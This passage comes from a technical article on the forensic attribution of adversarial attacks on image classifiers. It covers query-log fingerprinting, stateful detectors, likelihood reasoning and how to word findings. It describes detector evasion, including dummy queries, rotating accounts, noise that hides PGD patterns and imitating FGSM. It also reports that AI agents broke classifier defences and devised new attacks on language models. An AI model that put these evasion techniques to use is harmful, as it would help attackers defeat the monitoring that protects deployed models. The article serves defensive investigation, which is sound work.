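A smaller model with two procedures, noise and line search, shows how this works. A noise step produces a noisy-looking change 90% of the time, and a line-search step does so 10% of the time. Attack A stays in its current procedure 90% of the time, while attack B stays in it only 20% of the time. Both are equally likely to start in either procedure. The investigator sees two noisy changes in a row, which four hidden sequences could have produced:

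| Hidden procedures | Probability under attack A | Probability under attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, noise | 36.45% | 8.1% |
| Noise, line search | 0.45% | 3.6% |
| Line search, noise | 0.45% | 3.6% |
| Line search, line search | 0.45% | 0.1% |
| Total | 37.8% | 15.4% |

The first entry for attack A, for example, is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9. The totals favour attack A by a factor of about 2.5. After ten noisy changes in a row, the factor rises to about 1,800, so a long trace can identify an attack even though each change is ambiguous.

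With 12 procedures and 1,000 queries, there are far too many hidden sequences to list. The forward algorithm gets the same total by working through the trace one query at a time:

$$\alpha_{t+1}(j) = \Big[\sum_k \alpha_t(k)\,A_{kj}\Big]\,P_j(x_{t+1}\mid x_t)$$

Here α_t(k) is the probability of seeing the first t queries and being in procedure k at that point, A_kj is the probability that procedure j follows procedure k, and P_j is the emission probability for procedure j. The sum of the final α values is the likelihood of the trace. SEA calculates this likelihood for every attack it models and chooses the attack with the highest. It also calculates the most likely sequence of procedures, so an analyst can check the result query by query.

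The fingerprint is the table of transition probabilities that makes the observed trace most likely. SEA can estimate it from a single incident. For instance, in the fingerprint of L2 HopSkipJump, a step with the stronger kind of noise is followed by another of the same kind 95% of the time. The table has only 144 numbers and contains no images, so a company could share it without sharing its customers' pictures. When SEA has several fingerprints for an attack, it averages them and compares the average with the new fingerprint.

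### How well the fingerprints work

Gao and colleagues tested 11 variants of eight black-box attacks, among them Square Attack, NES and HopSkipJump. They gave SEA one trace of each variant and had it identify which variant produced each of the other traces, a task where random guessing would be right 9% of the time.

| Images | First answer correct | Correct answer among the top three |
|---|---|---|
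| ImageNet | 91–93% | 97–98% |
| CelebA (faces) | 92% | 93–95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80–83% | 93–96% |

The paper's summary says the first answer was right over 90% of the time and the top three included the right attack over 95% of the time, but only the ImageNet results meet both figures on every model tested. With ten fingerprints per attack, the first answer was right more than 95% of the time on ImageNet and more than 90% on CIFAR-10. SEA could also use fingerprints from one ImageNet model to identify attacks on another, and was right 84% to 91% of the time with one trace of each attack.

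The search for related queries recovered 96% of the attack queries and no unrelated ones. However, the researchers had mixed each trace with 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, which rarely resemble one another. A log from a fixed camera, where every frame shows the same street, would be a much harder test.

SEA is less reliable when the attack is missing from its database. The researchers tested this by removing each attack in turn and setting a similarity threshold below which SEA should return "unknown". It returned "unknown" as its first answer only 46% of the time. Much of the confusion was between closely related attacks, such as the L2 and L-infinity versions of HopSkipJump.

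The researchers also tried to disguise the attacks. Adding noisy dummy queries to HopSkipJump reduced SEA's accuracy from 93% to between 56% and 59%, but once SEA had a fingerprint of the disguised attack, it recognised the next one every time. When they changed the strength of GeoDA's noise, accuracy was as low as 57% at first and 100% once SEA had a fingerprint of the changed attack. When they rotated each query slightly at random, accuracy was 55% to 83% with one fingerprint per attack and at least 90% with five. They also mixed HopSkipJump with each of the other attacks, and SEA matched 71% to 92% of the mixtures to an earlier example.

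These recoveries depend on the attacker reusing the same disguise. Accuracy on first encounter is a better guide to how well the method will work against an attacker who keeps changing it. However, Gao and colleagues point out that the investigator can keep improving the analysis of a recorded trace, which the attacker can no longer change.

### Duplicated queries that identified a library

A trace can contain evidence of which software the attacker used, as well as which algorithm. Gao and colleagues ran SignOPT (another label-only attack) and the L2 version of Square Attack from two public libraries, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and BlackboxBench. SEA identified the attacks correctly in both cases, but the sequences of procedures differed between the libraries. In version 1.14 of ART, more than half the queries were exact duplicates.

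Inefficient code caused the differences between the two libraries' traces. ART's Square Attack submitted an image to check whether it already fooled the model, then submitted it again to get its score. In SignOPT, one line of code could run the same check twice. The traces from the two libraries were alike for about the first 500 queries, after which ART's began to repeat. When the researchers corrected the code, the differences disappeared. They reported the bugs to ART's developers, who have fixed one.

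An investigator who finds this pattern of repeats has reason to suspect ART 1.14 or code copied from it. The finished image would not show the repeats, because a duplicated query changes no pixels. Network software that resends failed requests also creates duplicates, but timestamps and response codes can help tell them apart. Resends usually follow errors or timeouts, whereas ART's duplicates follow successful answers at particular points in the algorithm.

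The finding also affects SEA's database. The researchers took their Square Attack traces from ART, and in the L2 fingerprint one common procedure leads to an exact repeat 100% of the time. That fingerprint partly reflects ART's code, so a trace from a different implementation may match it less closely.

### Finding related queries across accounts

SEA needs the images, and a million uncompressed colour images of 224 by 224 pixels occupy about 150 gigabytes. Shrinking them to 32 by 32 pixels reduces that to about 3 gigabytes, and SEA could still reach 90% accuracy on ImageNet if it had several fingerprints of each attack. The incident image should stay at full size. SEA took about 7 seconds to search 2,000 queries, so a log of millions needs a faster first filter.

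Stateful detectors keep a record of past queries and raise an alarm when a new query is too similar to earlier ones. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the approach, with a separate history for each account. A neural network reduces each image to a short list of numbers, and the detector measures how close a new query is to its nearest neighbours in that account's history.

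An attacker with several accounts can defeat this arrangement. The final version of *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the attacker moved to a new account after each detection, and the detector caught only 6 of 328 queries. An investigator who searched one account at a time would find about 50 queries in each and might not realise that the accounts were part of the same attack.

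Blacklight compares every query with all others on record, regardless of which account sent them. For a CIFAR-10 image, it rounds the pixel values to coarse steps, takes 3,053 overlapping runs of 20 values, and converts each run into a hash. It keeps 50 of the hashes and raises an alarm if more than 25 match those of an earlier query. Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it alters less than one of the 50 hashes.

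Li and colleagues report that Blacklight detected all eight attacks they tried, usually within the first nine queries. It flagged more than 96% of the queries in every attack except Boundary Attack. It falsely flagged 0.37% of a million ImageNet photographs and 1.74% of video frames. Storing the hashes for a million queries takes about 2 gigabytes.

These records have two drawbacks for an investigator. Blacklight stores hashes instead of images and clears them periodically, for example every day or two. The hashes can show which queries belong together, but SEA can't calculate pixel changes from them, so the system should save the images as soon as an alarm sounds. Blacklight also rejects the queries it detects, which cuts the trace short. Gao and colleagues suggest letting some attacks continue under observation, which is reasonable only if a wrong answer can't cause harm.

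Similar queries can also come from legitimate use, such as classifying stills from a security camera. For such cases, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) add a second test in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, which tracks the model's score for the first image's label across a group of similar queries. An attack chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift. The researchers expect the scores of ordinary stills to vary independently.

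In streams that mixed attack queries with photographs and camera stills, their detector caught essentially all the attack queries, with average false-alarm rates of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, compared with 31% and 42% for Blacklight at its default settings. The stills were in random order, which would remove any natural drift, but a separate test with successive stills produced no false alarms. A car slowly approaching a camera could still cause drift, so an investigator should look at the images before treating drift as evidence of an attack.

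Researchers have since developed attacks that evade detectors based on similarity alone. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues prove in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) that reducing false alarms lowers the limit on how many attack queries such a detector can catch. The trade-off gets worse as the attack queries become more spread out. When Lee and colleagues retuned Blacklight, for example, its false alarms fell to zero, but it caught only 67% of attack queries on CIFAR-10 and 54% on ImageNet.

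The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nobody probed the model. After an incident, the investigator can search the stored images again with a looser threshold, because they have a particular image to start from and a false match takes up some of an analyst's time instead of blocking a customer.

### When the log shows no probing

The investigator should first check that the log is complete. It should contain the incident image, and the number of entries should agree with billing or web-server records. The investigator also needs to know how long the system keeps queries and whether other routes to the model, such as a mobile app or a batch service, have separate logs. Running an authorised test attack will show whether a search of the log can find an attack.

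If the log is complete and contains nothing related to the image, a black-box attack on the deployed model is unlikely, though still possible if the queries were well disguised. The lack of related queries is consistent with a white-box attack, an example transferred from another model, or a physical patch prepared in advance. Chen and colleagues state that their method "by definition can not detect zero-query attacks", and neither Blacklight nor SEA can analyse transferred examples.

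A misclassified image with few similar queries before it in the log could be a white-box adversarial example, a transferred one, or an ordinary error, so the lack of queries doesn't establish whether there was an attack. Gao and colleagues suggest treating such an image as benign, but an investigator shouldn't adopt that rule, because it would dismiss both kinds of adversarial example.

A few near-copies of the image shortly before the incident suggest that the attacker made it elsewhere and used the deployed model to check it, as the red team in the ATLAS case did. If the log shows thousands of varied images from one source, the attacker may have been collecting the model's answers to train a substitute, then attacked the substitute. A search for images similar to the incident image could miss this stage, so the investigator should also look for unusual query volumes.

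When an attacker computes FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner offline, the log shows only a single query containing the finished image. Investigators can tell these attacks apart only by the image and the tests against candidate models. A black-box attack can also leave no series of queries in the log. If the perturbation has Square Attack's flat blocks but a complete log contains no related queries, the attacker may have run the attack on a private copy of the model or a substitute, so the thousands of queries never reached the target.

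## Limits of the finding and how to word it

A file can contain good evidence of PGD even though the person who submitted it never ran PGD. A short script can store a finished perturbation and add it to the clean image, producing the same file as the original attack without using a gradient or a search. Someone could also download a ready-made adversarial image and upload it.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for query logs, because "infinitely many programs can produce a given trace". Matching a log to an attack shows only that this attack is the most likely one on the list. They therefore define an attack by its behaviour, so programs with different code count as the same attack if their queries behave alike. This definition also suits images. Under it, "PGD" in a finding means any program whose output looks like PGD's, including FGSM when the two coincide.

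Evidence against an attack can be much firmer than evidence for one. A few mid-sized pixel changes are enough to exclude plain FGSM if the file preserves the original pixel values, but a histogram that fits PGD perfectly would also fit any other program that takes similar steps, including an unpublished one. An investigator can use a test to rank the candidate attacks and exclude some of them, but can't use it to prove that the attacker used the top-ranked one.

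### How much a single image reveals

Nicholson and Emanuele considered two possibilities before running their experiments. Very different algorithms might produce similar perturbations, as they suggested PGD and Square Attack might on the same network with the same budget. Or an image might have so many adversarial examples around it that each algorithm finds ones the others rarely reach. Their near-perfect accuracy on true perturbations supports the second possibility, at least for their five attacks on one undefended network. Ambati and colleagues start from that second view, building their system on the idea that attacks leave "peculiar signatures".

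*Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows theoretically, on a simplified task, that adversarial examples of different perturbation types follow different distributions, so they can be told apart. Its experiments with several norms and common image corruptions support this. A perturbation type here is a constraint, such as L2 or L-infinity, so the result is good support for naming the norm. It is little evidence about whether anyone can separate two algorithms that share a norm, such as PGD and AutoPGD.

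Gao and colleagues object that a finished image leaves out most of what the attacker's program did, such as the duplicated queries that identified one attack library. They also object that trained classifiers need so many examples that "the same attack must happen thousands of times" before anyone can recognise it. Nicholson and Emanuele did train on about 7,300 examples per class (124,156 for 17 classes), and Ambati and colleagues used about 12,000 per attack.

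For a public attack, the second objection isn't very serious, because an investigator can run the software as many times as necessary. It is much stronger for a private tool that has appeared in one incident. Training on fewer examples is possible, but the results are poor. *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks*, from 2021, reports just over 40% accuracy in telling eight attack types apart on ImageNet, with 25 examples of each. That is better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, but too low to support a finding.

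The first objection applies only when the attacker left a series of queries to read.

### What a label is worth

Suppose a classifier labels PGD images correctly 95% of the time and mislabels 5% of other attacks as PGD. If one attack in twenty is PGD, then 2,000 attacks include 100 that are PGD and 1,900 that aren't. The classifier labels 95 from each group as PGD, so a PGD label is right only half the time.

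The general rule separates what the test contributes from what was likely beforehand. If E is the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(\text{PGD}\mid E)}{P(\text{other}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid \text{PGD})}{P(E\mid \text{other})}\times\frac{P(\text{PGD})}{P(\text{other})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio: how many times as probable the evidence is if the attack was PGD as it is if the attack was something else. Here it is 95/5, or 19. The second fraction is the odds before the test, 1 to 19, and multiplying the two gives even odds. The same label is worth more or less depending on how common PGD is:

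| Share of attacks that are PGD | Chance that a PGD label is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 5 | 83% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

Nobody knows which row applies to real incidents, since the public record contains too few confirmed gradient attacks to tell. Gao and colleagues deal with this by assuming that all attacks are equally common, so their system can choose the attack with the highest likelihood. That is reasonable for comparing methods in a laboratory. In an incident report, it is better to give the likelihood ratio and show what it implies under several base rates, so that readers can take into account anything else they know about the attacker.

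A likelihood ratio also depends on which attacks "other" includes. The 5% error rate is an average over those attacks, so the classifier could still mislabel a close relative of PGD most of the time. If it labels 60% of AutoPGD images as PGD, the ratio for PGD against AutoPGD is only 95/60, or about 1.6. A PGD label may therefore be good evidence against Carlini-Wagner but almost useless for ruling out AutoPGD, so a report should state what each ratio compares.

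A ratio cannot be calculated for an attack nobody has thought of. The earlier test, which left some attacks out of training, gives only a rough idea of the risk.

### Twenty images from one incident

If each image gives a likelihood ratio of 19 and the images are independent, twenty PGD labels give a combined ratio of 19²⁰, a 26-digit number that is too large to be credible.

The images aren't independent, because they probably came from the same script and source model and went through the same processing. Suppose the classifier's 5% error rate comes from one attack program in twenty that it always mistakes for PGD. If the attacker used that program, all twenty images will get the same wrong label. Twenty labels are then no better evidence than one, and the ratio stays at 19. Real errors fall somewhere between this case and full independence. More images will average out errors that depend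 on the picture, such as a busy background that hides the perturbation, but not errors that depend on the program.

The same problem affects different measurements of one image. The share of values at the limit, the shape of the histogram and a neural network's label all come from the same pixels, so multiplying their ratios counts the same evidence several times. A query log is a more independent source.

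Testing whole simulated incidents is a sensible way to estimate the ratio. For example, the investigator makes 60 sets of twenty images with different versions of PGD and another 60 sets with other L-infinity attacks, using as many different programs as possible, and gives each set one overall verdict. If the pattern found in the evidence appears in 54 of the PGD sets and 3 of the others, the ratio is 90% divided by 5%, or 18.

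That estimate is rough. With only 3 false matches in 60, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%, so the ratio could be as low as 6 or as high as 90. Even with no false matches in 60, the rate could still be nearly 5%. The sets also have to resemble the evidence, which takes more work than making a lot of them.

### An attacker who expects the analysis

Some traces are very easy for an attacker to remove. In the constructed case of the twenty images, PGD's steps of 2 levels left a comb pattern, with more changes at even levels than at odd ones. The attacker could erase this pattern by adding noise that raises a quarter of the values by one level, lowers another quarter by one level and leaves the rest alone. The shares at 3, 4 and 5 levels would then go from 4%, 7% and 4% to about 5.3%, 5.5% and 5.8%.

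The noise hardly weakens the attack, because its effects mostly cancel out. It also spreads the spike at 8 to 7 and 9, so an investigator might report a budget of 9. But most of the changes are still large and close to a common limit, so they are still evidence of an L-infinity attack.

Recompression removes more, and the attacker can check afterwards that the image still fools the model. But many websites and messaging apps recompress every upload, so recompression isn't evidence of concealment.

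An attacker can also combine constraints. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) trains models to resist several norms at once. Its simpler training methods run PGD separately under each norm and combine the results, while its main method combines all the norms in a single PGD-style attack. That attack was designed for training, but an image made with it may lack the usual traces of any one norm, and a report that assigns the image to a single norm would misdescribe the attack.

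Imitation differs from concealment because the attacker wants the investigator to name a particular attack. With one line of code, an attacker can make PGD's histogram look like FGSM's by increasing every change to the full budget while keeping its sign. The histogram will then have FGSM's two spikes, and the image is likely to still fool an undefended model. The signs of the changes will still differ from those of the gradient at the clean image, so an investigator with the source model can detect the imitation. The attacker could pass that test only by matching the gradient's sign at every value, which would make the attack FGSM.

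The cheapest way to imitate a group that uses a public tool is to run the tool.

A trained attack classifier is an easier target than a gradient test. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) introduced an attacker that fools an image classifier and a detector at the same time, and a way to train the detector to resist it. The same approach could work against an attack classifier. The attacker would take the formula given earlier for evading a detector and replace the detector's score with the cross-entropy between the attack classifier's output and the attack they want the investigator to name. Nicholson and Emanuele explicitly assumed that nobody would attack their classifier, so their accuracy figures don't apply when someone does.

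The investigator's best protection is to combine methods that are hard to fool at the same time. If a neural network labels an image as Carlini-Wagner but 60% of the image's pixel values changed by exactly 8 levels, the label is wrong. Training a private classifier after the incident also helps, although a disguise made to fool one network may also fool another.

Maini and colleagues studied how much effectiveness an attacker loses by disguising the perturbation type, using a defence called PROTECTOR. It first classifies the perturbation type, then passes the image to a model trained to resist that type. They show in theory that the attacker faces a trade-off between fooling the classifier and fooling the model. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR beat earlier defences based on adversarial training by more than 5% when the attacker could use any of three norms.

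Disguising an attack can weaken it enough to make it fail, as the four-pixel classifier shows. With each change limited to 1, steps of equal size were just enough to flip the label. To pass for an L2 attack, the changes must be proportional to the weights of 4, −2, 1 and 0. The largest such perturbation within the limit is (−1, +0.5, −0.25, 0), which lowers the score only from +6 to +0.75, so the label doesn't flip.

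The trade-off probably protects an investigator less than it protects PROTECTOR, because most deployed models have no second stage that specialises in the disguised attack. On an undefended network, a budget of 8 levels is usually far more than the attacker needs to fool it, and the attacker can use the rest for the disguise.

Disguising a query log is harder in some ways. Gao and colleagues raised the learning rate of the NES attack by a factor of up to 1,000, and their system still recognised every trace. Noisy dummy queries were more effective. They often caused the system to rank a wrong attack first, but the right one stayed among the top three at least 93% of the time. If the attacker may have disguised the queries, it is safer to report a short list of candidate attacks than a single one.

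### Attack code written by AI

Identification depends on a list of candidate attacks. Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2022), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, criticise detectors for the same dependence. Training a detector on a fixed list biases it towards the listed attacks, while real attackers' strategies can vary widely even under the same constraints. AI agents that write attack code make this problem worse, because creating a custom attack no longer requires an expert.

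*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents can attack defended image classifiers. Each agent received the code for a defence and the paper describing it, and had to write a program that produced images to fool the classifier. The test used 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten them to be easy to analyse.

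In the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the real ones. The best agent on the real defences broke 21%. In the final version later that year, Carlini and colleagues reached 30% with Claude Opus 4. The conference abstract gives 37% on the real defences for the best combination of agents, and 87% on the course defences. AI models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current agent would fail to do. Most attackers also face an easier task, since standard PGD breaks an undefended classifier.

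The benchmark is less useful to an investigator because it scores only how well the images work, regardless of the method. An agent that broke a defence could have invented an attack or run ordinary PGD with a corrected gradient. In the second case, the image might well have PGD's usual traces. The agents' logs are public, in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, so someone could use them to count how many successful attacks left a familiar pattern.

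Agents can also develop new attacks. In *Claudini* (ICML 2026), they started from a library of more than 30 attacks on language models and developed new ones that worked better. There is no apparent reason why a similar project would be harder for image classifiers.

Findings about the constraint should hold up best, because a program that limits pixel changes to 8 levels produces images within that limit, whoever or whatever wrote it. Findings about a named algorithm are less reliable, since an agent can easily change the step rule or the loss. Unusual code is also weaker evidence of a skilled attacker than it was in 2020, when DARPA hoped to learn about attackers from their tools.

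Investigators could test their own methods by asking one of the same agents to write fifty different attacks under the same norm and budget, then counting how many their attack classifier confidently labels as PGD. This would give a more realistic false-match rate than another test on the standard library attacks.

### Choosing the words

A finding should go only as far as the evidence for it. The scale below is a suggestion, not an established standard.

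| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Consistent with a bounded L-infinity attack" | A residual or an imperfect clean image, with changes that such an attack could have produced |
| "An L-infinity attack with a budget of about 8 levels fits better than the alternatives tested" | The exact clean image, a sharp limit in the histogram, and tests of L2 attacks, patches and re-saving |
| "PGD with steps of about 2 levels is the best fit among the attacks tested" | The same evidence from several images, reruns of other L-infinity attacks, and settings chosen on half of the images and checked on the rest |
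| "Computed on model M or a close relative" | Gradient agreement far above the level for mismatched images and independent models, with M's known relatives tested too |
| "Matches this tool and setting" | A rerun that reproduces the file almost value for value, with the software version, settings and any random seed on record |

The fourth wording concerns the source model, so an investigator may be able to use it without knowing the algorithm. Even the last wording uses "matches" rather than "was made with", because a copy of the tool's code or a stored copy of its output would match equally well.

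Readers tend to take "consistent with" as a stronger claim than it is. A faint, noisy residual may be consistent with PGD, FGSM, AutoPGD and a badly compressed photograph. A report that mentions only PGD is accurate but misleading, so the other explanations belong in the same sentence, or at least the next one.

Percentages also need a stated source. Someone else can check a test result such as "The software identified 57 of 60 test sets correctly", whereas "The software was 95% confident" describes a neural network's output, which may be high even for an attack that was not in its training data.

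For the constructed case of the twenty images, with the 120 test sets described above, the finding might read:

> The examiner compared twenty PNG files, as the server received them, with the matching images from a public dataset. The largest change in every file was 8 levels. About 60% of the colour values across the set changed by that amount, and changes of 2, 4 and 6 levels were more common than odd ones. An L-infinity attack with a budget of about 8 levels explains these changes better than an L2 attack, a patch or re-saving. Of the attacks tested, PGD with steps of 2 levels and a random start fits best. The same pattern appeared in 54 of 60 test sets made with PGD and in 3 of 60 made with other L-infinity attacks. Plain FGSM and Square Attack do not fit. AutoPGD is less likely but possible, and so is a program that was not tested. The examiner did not have the source model and draws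 no conclusion about where the attacker computed the changes. PGD software is free to download, and nothing in the files indicates who used it.

The last sentence of that finding matters because people may take "attribution" to mean identifying the attacker. Nicholson and Emanuele suggest that reverse engineering attacks could deter bad actors through the threat of attribution. But their method identifies an algorithm and its budget, which is unlikely to deter someone who used a free library. Gao and colleagues are more cautious and say their system doesn't aim to identify the attacker. They compare it to malware tracking, in which analysts link incidents that show the same behaviour.

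Shared behaviour is stronger evidence of a link between incidents when the behaviour is rare. A shared budget of 8 levels with steps of 2 is almost no evidence, because those are standard settings. Two incidents with steps of 2.37 levels and the same mistake in saving the file are more likely to involve the same script, though two people may have copied it from the same place.

The same reasoning applies to a suspect. Suppose the images match the output of a public attack library, which is installed on the suspect's laptop and on the computers of half the other people who could have carried out the attack. If the attacker's computer would certainly have the library, finding it on the laptop gives a likelihood ratio of only 2. Finding a private script there that reproduces the files exactly would be far stronger evidence connecting the laptop to the images, but investigators would still need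 login records or similar evidence to establish who ran the script.
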